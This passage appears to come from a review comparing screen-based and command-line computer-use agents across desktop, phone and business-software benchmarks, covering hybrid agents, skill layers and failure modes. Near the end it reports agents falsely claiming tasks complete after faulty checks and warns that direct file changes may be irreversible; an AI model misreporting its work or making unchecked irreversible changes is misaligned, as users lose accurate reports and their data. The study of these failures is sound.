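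Two features of *OpenComputer* may favour graphical agents. The researchers designed every task so that an agent could complete it through ordinary use of the desktop. In programs where saving matters, their harness also tries to save the work after the agent stops, so a graphical agent that forgets to save can still pass. The researchers' own explanation is that seeing the application helps with many desktop tasks, even ones that commands can solve.

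### Phones

Commands did better in the phone study by Gu and colleagues. They gave coding agents a text connection to an Android phone, with no screenshots or descriptions of the screen, and compared them with three graphical agents that they could run themselves. These are the results for the strongest agents on each side, averaged over three runs:

| Tasks | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, graphical |
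|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, all 116 | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| AndroidWorld, the 103 that commands can solve | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| MobileWorld, all 117 | 51.9% | 43.2% |
| MobileWorld, the 101 that commands can solve | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| 45 tasks written for the study | 68.9% | 33.3% |

The lead on AndroidWorld is about three tasks. It also depends on excluding results that the researchers could not reproduce. The developers of UI-Venus, another graphical agent, report 77.6% but have not released their evaluation code. The lead is clearer on MobileWorld, whose tasks are longer and more often involve several apps. But only two of the four command-line agents beat GUI-Owl there, and the weakest scored 16.8%.

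The command-line agent, Claude Code, passed none of the tasks for which the researchers found no command-line solution. Based on the percentages, GUI-Owl passed about half of the 13 such tasks on AndroidWorld and 12 of the 16 on MobileWorld.

The gap between command-line and graphical agents was much larger on the 45 tasks that the researchers wrote to show the terminal's advantage. The researchers confirmed that commands could solve every task, but did not require that the tasks also be solvable through the graphical interface. One task was to find out whether anyone had sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. On tasks like this, which combine information from several apps, the command-line agents passed 26–48%, while no graphical agent passed more than about 11%.

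People who reviewed the tasks judged them realistic, so the results are useful evidence that commands work better for some everyday requests. But the results don't show how common such requests are, and the command-line agents also had the stronger models.

### Business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for both agents in each comparison. The 729 test tasks covered three platforms: ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and orders. The researchers work at ServiceNow.

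The terminal agent writes code that sends requests to the platform's API, the interface through which programs read and change its records. The web agent uses a browser, where it reads a text description of each page as well as screenshots and can run code in the page. The results therefore don't apply directly to agents that see only screenshots.

| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | Cost per task, web | Cost per task, terminal |
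|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 34.8% | 54.5% | $0.21 | $0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.0% | 46.1% | $0.20 | $0.04 |

The first three models succeeded about equally often with terminal and graphical control, and the main difference was cost. Gemini did clearly better in the terminal. The two small open models also did better there, by about 20 points, so the terminal's advantage doesn't depend on the model being exceptionally good at programming. Smaller models seem to have more trouble with long browser sessions than with writing requests.

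The results differed by platform, which the overall averages don't show. On ServiceNow, the terminal agent scored higher with all four large models, but by less than two points with two of them. On GitLab, the web agent scored higher with all four, by 2 to 10 points. On ERPNext, each agent scored higher with two of the models.

With Sonnet on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Results would also differ on some tasks between two runs of the same agent, but some of these differences clearly come from the interface. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent failed every task that required this. It sent what looked like the right request and received a success code, but nothing changed, because the feature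 depends on cookies stored in the browser.

The web agent did no better than the terminal agent at reading figures from dashboard charts, although the terminal agent has to recalculate each figure from the underlying records and its answer may differ from the chart because of rounding. The clearest gap that Bechard and colleagues identify in the terminal agent's abilities is in using drag-and-drop tools for designing automated workflows, which the platform's public API doesn't cover. Their benchmark contains no tasks that involve these tools.

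The researchers also tested agents with ready-made tools, each for a specific operation such as creating an incident record. The ServiceNow set had 83 tools, but 210 of the platform's 330 tasks required something none of them could do, and the agents passed only 12–19%. When the researchers replaced the set with a single tool that could send any request to the API, the overall success rate was 73.5% with Sonnet and 79.2% with Opus, about the same as with a terminal. This agent cost less than the terminal agent, though it had no shell and could not write files.

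Access to the whole API therefore explains most of the terminal's advantage over ready-made tools. The lack of such access also helps explain the low scores in *GUI vs. CLI*, where the agents had only an incomplete set of prepared commands.

The platform tasks are fairly simple, and most need only a few API requests. The checks tested only for the requested change, but a separate audit of the agents' requests found that unintended changes were rare with both interfaces. The researchers adapted most of the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks for web agents, so they did not choose these tasks to favour the terminal.

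### OSWorld without its screen

Much of OSWorld, a test of graphical agents, doesn't require a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal. In a further 30%, the terminal and Python scripts could replace much of the intended work in the graphical interface. The instructions for one task require a command that closes a frozen program. Another task is to install an extension in VS Code, which takes a few clicks or one command.

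A graphical agent can also run commands by opening a terminal on the desktop. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. A high OSWorld score therefore only partly measures how well an agent uses menus and buttons.

In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a post on Bowen Wang's research blog, tested how far coding agents could get on OSWorld-Verified. The agents received each task inside the benchmark's virtual machine, with no added system for controlling the screen. The post gives their scores both from the benchmark's own checks and after an audit, beside published scores for the same models using the screen:

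| Model | Screen, published score | Coding agent, benchmark's checks | Coding agent, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% |

Graphical agents scored higher in both cases, by 25 to 28 points on the benchmark's checks, or by 7 to 10 points if the coding agents' audited scores are right. The larger gap may overstate the lead, because a check written with a graphical agent in mind may reject a valid result that a coding agent reached in another way. The smaller gap compares audited scores with unaudited ones, since the post has no audited scores for the graphical agents, and an audit might raise those too.

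In a similar test on OSWorld, Li and colleagues, the WeaveBench researchers, found that a command-line agent with no access to the screen was about as accurate as a graphical agent with the same model and needed about half as many steps. The two results conflict on the unaudited scores but are much closer after the audit. Differences between the harnesses and their instructions could explain some of the remaining difference.

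Epoch AI's estimate of how many tasks can be done without the screen looks conservative. Its two groups add up to about 45% of the tasks, and many in the larger group still need some use of the screen. Codex passed 54.0% without using the screen, even under the stricter scoring. Agents may have found ways to complete tasks through configuration files and scripts that a human reviewer would not think of.

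Yutori's August list shows that graphical agents have also improved since the spring, so a new comparison would need equally recent models for the terminal agents.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the commands could do, how the researchers selected tasks, and which models they used. Leads in the last column are in percentage points:

| Experiment | What the commands could do | Selection of tasks | Models | Higher success rate |
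|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI vs. CLI*, original commands | Only prepared operations | Desktop tasks, reworded and balanced | GPT-5.4 on screen, GPT-5.5 with commands | Screen, by 11 |
| *GUI vs. CLI*, repaired commands | Prepared operations, extended to satisfy the checks | The same tasks | The same models | Commands, by 10 |
| *OpenComputer* | Prepared operations, shell and Python | Desktop tasks in applications suited to both | Sonnet 4.6 on both sides | Screen, by 6 |
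| Gu and colleagues, AndroidWorld | Shell access to the phone | Existing phone benchmark | Opus 4.7 with commands, small open model on screen | Commands, by 2.5 |
| Gu and colleagues, 45 new tasks | Shell access to the phone | Chosen to show the advantage of commands | The same models | Commands, by 36 |
| Bechard and colleagues | Any request to the platform's API | Business tasks, many from web benchmarks | Same model on both sides, six models | Even for three models; commands, by 9 to 21, for the others |
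| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Coding agent inside the virtual machine | Existing desktop benchmark | Same model on both sides, two models | Screen, by 7 to 28 |
| Li and colleagues, OSWorld | Commands without any view of the screen | Existing desktop benchmark | Same model on both sides | About even |

What the commands can do explains more of the pattern than the type of computer does. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the lead switched between graphical and terminal agents when the researchers filled gaps in the commands, although the tasks and models stayed the same. In the business study, the same model did badly with the ready-made tools and well with the unrestricted API. These comparisons are the strongest evidence because each changed little else.

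The choice of tasks can largely determine which agent scores higher. The same command-line agent led GUI-Owl by 2.5 points on an existing phone benchmark and by 36 points on tasks chosen to suit commands. Newer benchmarks also differ in how much they depend on the screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* mainly tests the operation of graphical programs, whereas only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool.

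*WeaveBench* is an extreme case because all 114 of its tasks require both interfaces. No model passed more than 1.8% of them with the screen alone or 3.5% with commands alone. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports similarly low scores for a different agent on the same tasks, 6.6 with the screen and 11.5 with commands. Differences between scores this low are weak evidence about which interface is better for ordinary work.

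Differences between models can bias a comparison in either direction. Terminal agents had the stronger models in both the mobile study and the best-against-best comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*. This probably inflated their results, though graphical agents still did better in *GUI vs. CLI*. When both sides used the same model and the agents could write code freely, the results ranged from a moderate lead for graphical agents on desktop applications to a large lead for terminal agents on platforms with broad APIs.

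### When each interface wins

Terminal agents are likely to outperform graphical agents when commands can reach everything the agent needs to read and change. Their advantage grows when the task covers many items or combines information from several places, as in the phone tasks. Commands also suit some work that looks visual, such as diagrams, if the program stores the content as named parts. Smaller models did better with commands than with graphical control on all three business platforms.

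Graphical agents are likely to do better than terminal agents when commands are missing or unreliable, or when the result depends on something that exists only in the running application, such as ServiceNow's user-switching feature. They also do well when the program guides the user through a procedure and fills in the right defaults. They don't need anyone to prepare a skill layer first, which is an advantage for the many desktop programs that have no good commands.

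With a strong model, a short task and full API access, the success rates of terminal and graphical agents may be too close to matter. Commands are then usually the better choice because they cost less. In the business study, the web agent cost two to eight times as much as the terminal agent with the large models. Commands were also faster in *GUI vs. CLI* and *OpenComputer* whenever the same model was tested with both methods. On a desktop program, though, the faster agent may fail more often. At *OpenComputer*'s rates, a user who gave Sonnet 100 tasks would save more than 13 hours of running time by using commands but would have about six more failures to find and fix.

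## Agents that combine the screen with commands

Commands work better for some operations and the screen for others, so a hybrid agent should in principle do at least as well as an agent limited to one of them. But a hybrid agent also has to choose between them at each step, and a bad choice can make it fail a task that it would have completed with a single interface.

### How the agent chooses

CoAct-1 was the leading system on OSWorld in July 2025. Its coordinating model gave each part of a task either to a programmer agent, which wrote Python or Bash scripts, or to an operator agent, which used the mouse and keyboard.

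In VLAA-GUI, a framework built by Han and colleagues, the main agent chooses at each step whether to click, type, or call a coding agent. The coding agent can run code for up to 20 steps and then returns a report. The prompt allows this call in only three cases: the task needs edits to at least 20 cells or lines, the task needs a substantial calculation, or the main agent is stuck while using the screen. The prompt forbids the call for changes that take three screen actions or fewer, and for charts, pivot tables and visual layout.

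In *CUA-Universe*, one model outputs either a screen action or a command at each step, without a separate programmer. If it outputs a command, the harness fills in the path of the working file where needed, runs the command, and adds the exit code and printed output to the model's next observation.

### Forcing a change after repeated failure

An agent may also stick with an interface that isn't working. VLAA-GUI therefore has a component called the loop breaker, which runs after every action and keeps two counts. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the screen before it, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The counts are

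$$r_t = \sum_{i=t-1}^{t} [\,a_i = a_t \text{ and } o_{i+1} \approx o_i\,], \qquad s_t = \sum_{i=t-2}^{t} [\,o_i \approx o_t\,].$$

The first is the number of times the agent took its current action in the last two steps without visible effect. When it reaches 2, the agent must switch to another way of acting, for example from a keyboard shortcut to a menu, or from a menu to a command. The second is the number of times the current screen has appeared in the last three steps. When it reaches 3, the agent must change its whole strategy, for example from searching through menus to editing the file with a script.

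These counts miss some long loops, such as a cycle through five different dialog boxes, so a separate model call reviews the recent history after every action and returns "keep" or "switch". After a "switch", the harness forbids the repeated action on the next step.

This would help an agent that keeps pressing Control+S on a Mac. After the second press with no visible effect, it would have to try something else, such as the File menu. But the two counts can't help an agent that presses the shortcut once and then says the task is done.

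Han and colleagues measured the effect on OSWorld by removing the loop breaker:

| Model | Step budget | Success without loop breaker | Success with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 62.70% | 64.13% | +1.43 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% | +1.44 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 49.30% | 43.15% | −6.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% | +4.24 |
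| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% | +1.82 |

Gemini gets into loops about twice as often as Sonnet, so it has more to gain from the loop breaker. With a limit of 100 steps, the loop breaker cut the share of Gemini's steps spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%. With a limit of 15 steps, the forced changes used up actions the agent needed, and it completed about 22 fewer tasks. The gains of one or two points are small enough to be due to chance.

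The effect was larger on Windows Agent Arena, where removing the loop breaker lowered Gemini's score from 60.4% to 52.6% at 50 steps. Adding it to CoAct-1 raised that agent's score on 60 OSWorld tasks by only 0.9 points. None of these tests measures how much of the benefit comes from switching to commands, because the loop breaker can also force a change from one screen action to another. The researchers did not try other thresholds.

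### What commands add to a graphical agent

*CUA-Universe* compares the same models with and without commands on 244 OSWorld tasks, leaving out those that involve several applications or the operating system's own settings. The best-known result is for a small model that the researchers trained themselves. With commands, it completed 41 more tasks:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands | Net change in tasks completed |
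|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | +3 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | +8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | +2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 23.4% | 40.2% | +41 |

The 41 is the difference between two totals, 57 and 98, although the researchers describe it as the number of failures turned into successes. If commands also caused some new failures, more than 41 tasks went from failure to success.

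Other models did lose some tasks when they could use commands. The scores for each application show that GPT-5.5 gained eight tasks across Chrome, LibreOffice Calc and the media player VLC, but lost five across the image editor GIMP and LibreOffice's presentation and word-processing programs. Kimi K2.5 gained seven tasks and lost five, and Seed2.1 Pro gained 12 and lost four. Calc improved for all three models, which makes sense for work on many cells. Most of the other changes are one to three tasks per application, and repeated runs of the same agent can differ by that much.

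The trained model's large gain partly reflects its training data. It learned from 4,923 successful runs by Kimi K2.5 in which both interfaces were available, so taking the commands away removed something it had learned to rely on. EvoCUA-8B, a model of similar size, scored 40.6% with the screen alone, about the same as the trained model's 40.2% with both. The trained model had also practised on the eight applications used in the test. A version trained only on eight other applications scored 27.4% with commands, compared with 24.2% for the untrained model. Some skill at combining the interfaces evidently carries over to unfamiliar programs, but most of the gain from training came from practice with the programs in the test.

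### Prepared skills and repeated success on a Mac

The gains can be much larger on a Mac. Fu and colleagues ran the same models in three set-ups on MacAgentBench, where nearly 60% of the tasks involve both the screen and commands. The first set-up allowed only screen actions. The second was Agent S3, which divides work among several agents and can run code. The third was OpenClaw, which runs inside the Mac and has a shell, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling programs) and a library of prewritten skills for common operations.

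| | Screen only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all four attempts | 28.4% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks with a prepared skill | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks without one | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all four attempts | 36.7% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
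| GPT-5.4, tasks with a prepared skill | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks without one | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points higher overall in OpenClaw than with the screen alone. It scored about 10 points higher on tasks that had a skill, but about 12 points lower on tasks that had none. The plain graphical agent would therefore be the better choice for tasks outside the skill library.

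Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its skills. The GPT-5.4 results are consistent with this, as is the comparison with Agent S3, which did slightly better than OpenClaw with Claude on tasks without skills. But Claude's gain over using the screen alone was almost as large on tasks without a skill (29.4 points) as on tasks with one (33.5 points), so it probably came mostly from the shell and AppleScript. The researchers compared tasks that a skill covered with tasks that none did, and did not rerun the same tasks with the skills removed, so differences between the tasks could also explain part of the results.

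Claude also had more to gain from commands than GPT-5.4 because it performed worse with the screen alone. It averaged 27.1 steps per task, twice as many as GPT-5.4, and scored 19 points lower.

The rows for all four attempts show how dependable the agents are. In OpenClaw, Claude solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 82.8%. But Claude passed all four attempts on 58.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on only 38.5%. The benchmark consists of 169 basic tasks in four versions each, with different wording, file names and dates. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 169 tasks, so the four attempts are probably these four versions. If so, the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time reflects both how well a model handles small changes in a request and how much its runs vary. Access to commands doubled the share of tasks that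 Claude passed in all four attempts but barely changed GPT-5.4's share.

### An agent that works through the terminal

*CUAWRIGHT* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a terminal. The agent can still use the screen through separate commands that take a screenshot, load the image into the model's input, move the mouse and press keys. It therefore sees the screen only when it requests a screenshot, instead of receiving a new one at every step.

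GPT-5.5 fully completed 25.7% of 105 OSWorld 2.0 tasks with CUAWright, compared with 13.9% in the official results, and the cost per task fell from $16.1 to $10.1. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the completion rates were nearly the same (27.6% and 27.3%), but CUAWright cost $4.4 per task instead of $13.9. Part of that saving came from an OpenAI price cut, without which CUAWright would have cost $5.7 per task. The official runs used a different harness and all 108 tasks.

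Some of the savings come from small programs that the agents write. To file an expense claim, one agent wrote an 18-line script that opened an email and printed its contents, and a 12-line script that searched the bank's transactions. It ran the scripts a total of 13 times to match receipts with payments. In another task, an agent combined 13 scanned documents into one labelled image and examined them all at once. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one such program in 89 of the 105 tasks, but reused only about a quarter of the programs.

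Lu and colleagues also divided GPT-5.6 Sol's runs by whether the agent had used the mouse or keyboard:

| What the agent used | Runs | Fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 30 | 10 (33.3%) | 71.9% |
| Terminal with mouse or keyboard | 75 | 19 (25.3%) | 66.3% |

This doesn't show that avoiding the mouse made the agent more successful. The agent chose its method, so the two groups contain different tasks. Installing a software package needs no mouse, but a puzzle with pieces to drag does, and the puzzle may be harder. Failure can also lead to mouse use, because an agent may try clicking when its commands don't work. The numbers are also small. If two of the ten successful terminal-only runs had failed, that group's success rate would have been 26.7%, almost the same as the other group's.

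The labels are also imprecise. "Terminal only" includes runs in which a script found a button on a web page and clicked it through the browser's debugging connection. A run counted as mixed even if the agent used a simulated key press just to bring a window to the front. To measure the effect of the mouse, the researchers would have to give the agent the same tasks with and without a mouse.

They did run such a test for direct file access by telling GPT-5.6 Sol not to create or edit files by command, so it had to make changes through the applications. On the same tasks, its full-completion rate fell from 27.6% to 15.5%, and its partial score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. This is much better evidence that commands help, although the result applies to one model and one harness.

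### How developers build a skill layer

A general terminal can change files, but many programs have no convenient commands for their own functions. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, describe how to add them. A coding agent or a developer follows these steps:

1. Find out how the program works beneath its windows: its file format, its scripting functions, any existing commands, and how it handles undo.
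2. Group the new commands by what the user works on, such as pages, layers or tracks.
3. Write commands that read the current state first, and then commands that change it.
4. Use the real program to produce the final output. LibreOffice, for example, can export a PDF without opening a window.
5. Test the exported file itself, for example by checking its format or the length of a video.
6. Write instructions that tell an agent which commands exist and how to use them.

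The fourth and fifth steps guard against false success. For instance, the export command for GIMP reports an error if GIMP runs but produces no file. Yang and colleagues accept that an agent still needs the screen when a program hides its state, has no functions commands can call, can't produce its output without a window, or gives a result visible only on the screen.

The main weakness is missing commands. *A Decade in a Day* tested commands generated with CLI-Anything on 368 tasks in eight applications. An agent using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 17.4% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. When the same model instead wrote code against each application's own programming functions, it solved 68.5%. Missing commands caused 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything. In the mapping program QGIS, for example, no command could create a print layout. This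 agrees with *GUI vs. CLI*, in which repairing the commands raised an agent's score.

*A Decade in a Day* introduces ANIS, a more thorough generator. ANIS searches the running application for registered operations, object properties and menu items, and has a language model write a command for each. It then runs the command, saves the file, reopens it, and keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads it. The process takes 17 to 36 hours per application and yields more than 20 times as many commands as CLI-Anything.

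With these commands, DeepSeek solved 72.3% of the tasks and used about 73% fewer tokens than when it wrote its own code. ANIS also finds sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests and combines each into a single command, such as one that creates a map layout with its legend, scale bar and title. Adding ten such commands raised the score to 74.5%.

ANIS still misses operations that depend on hidden conditions. A command in the 3D program Blender may work only if the right object is selected and the program is in the right editing mode. If the generator doesn't reproduce those conditions, the trial fails and the generator discards a useful command. In FreeCAD, the agent solved 77.4% of tasks with ANIS but 96.8% by writing its own code. In Lu and colleagues' approach, the agent writes a tool when it needs one. This avoids guessing in advance which commands a task will require,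 but the agent must write correct code during the run.

### Offering both interfaces does not ensure a good choice

*Computer Agent Arena*, which tests agents on real users' tasks, found that agents with extra tools often did worse, possibly because people ask for things the tools don't cover, as in the MacAgentBench tasks without skills.

Models may also ignore the commands. *CUA-Universe* includes 160 further tasks that were meant to need both interfaces. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B used no commands at all, and EvoCUA-8B used them for only 3% of its actions. GPT-5.5 used only commands and had the highest score, which suggests that many of these tasks didn't need the screen.

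In *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale compared commands and structured tools more directly, offering the same operations through each. A model calls a structured tool by filling in named fields. The 50 tasks came from two simulated businesses. Neither method used the screen, so the results apply to the choice between two text interfaces.

With Claude Opus 4.6, commands did better on tasks that required searching through many records, with a success rate of 17.7% against 8.5% for the structured tools. On lighter tasks, the structured tools did better, at 11.8% against 7.3%. Models given both could have used each where it worked best, but they almost always used the structured tools.

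The researchers then assigned broad searches to the commands and precise reads and changes to the tools. GPT-5.4 did significantly better with this fixed division than when it could choose freely. For the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success rates were similar under all the arrangements, so the problem may matter less as models improve. Costs still differed, and which interface was cheaper depended on the model.

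Agents that could use both the screen and commands also did better when given hints about which operations suited which interface. *CUA-Universe* tested these hints on 320 of its generated tasks. The share of runs that a model judge accepted rose from 44% to 51% for Kimi K2.5 and from 45% to 54% for Seed2.1 Pro, and both used fewer steps. The agents had the same commands with and without the hints, so the commands alone can't explain the improvement.

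### New ways to fail

When an agent uses both the screen and commands, an open application can hold a different version of a file from the one on disk. Suppose a spreadsheet is open in Calc and the agent corrects it with a script. The script changes the file on disk, but Calc still has the old version in memory. The next screenshot shows the old values, so the agent may treat the script as failed and repeat the work. If it presses Control+S in Calc, it may overwrite the corrections with the old version. A harness that saves open documents before the final-state check could also overwrite them after the agent has stopped.

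Conversely, if the agent types a new value into the spreadsheet and runs a script before saving, the script reads the old value.

*CUA-Universe* refreshes the application's window after a command changes the file, so it shows the current version. Some of its commands, including those for the sound editor Audacity, go to the running program instead of the file, so there is only one version. Without such help, an agent can save and close the document before running a command on it, then reopen it afterwards.

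Commands can also succeed without producing the right result. *A Decade in a Day* describes a Blender task in which a chair had to face a table. One agent turned the chair by 180 degrees and received a success message, but because of its starting angle, the chair ended up sideways to the table. An agent that could read the starting angle set the right rotation and passed. When the researchers forbade commands that read a file's state, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% across all tasks and from 63.2% to 32.9% on Calc tasks.

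An agent can also read back its result and still falsely claim completion. In the study's earlier tests, in which agents wrote code that called each application's own functions, 581 runs ended in a false completion. The agent had made some kind of check in 569 of them, and in 416 of those it had independently read back the saved result. It may have checked the wrong property or overlooked the error.

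Small inaccuracies are easy to miss. GPT-5.6 Sol's most common failure in CUAWright was output that looked right but wasn't precise enough, which affected 19.0% of the tasks. Another 10.5% had the right content in the wrong place. In one presentation task, run with additional agents to review the work, a reviewing agent found nothing wrong with the slides, even though two text boxes were about 0.6 centimetres apart and the check required about 2.75.

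A wrong command can also do lasting damage. Lu and colleagues warn that direct changes to files and settings may be irreversible, especially when the agent has seen only part of the computer's state. They tested CUAWright in controlled environments and left safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work.
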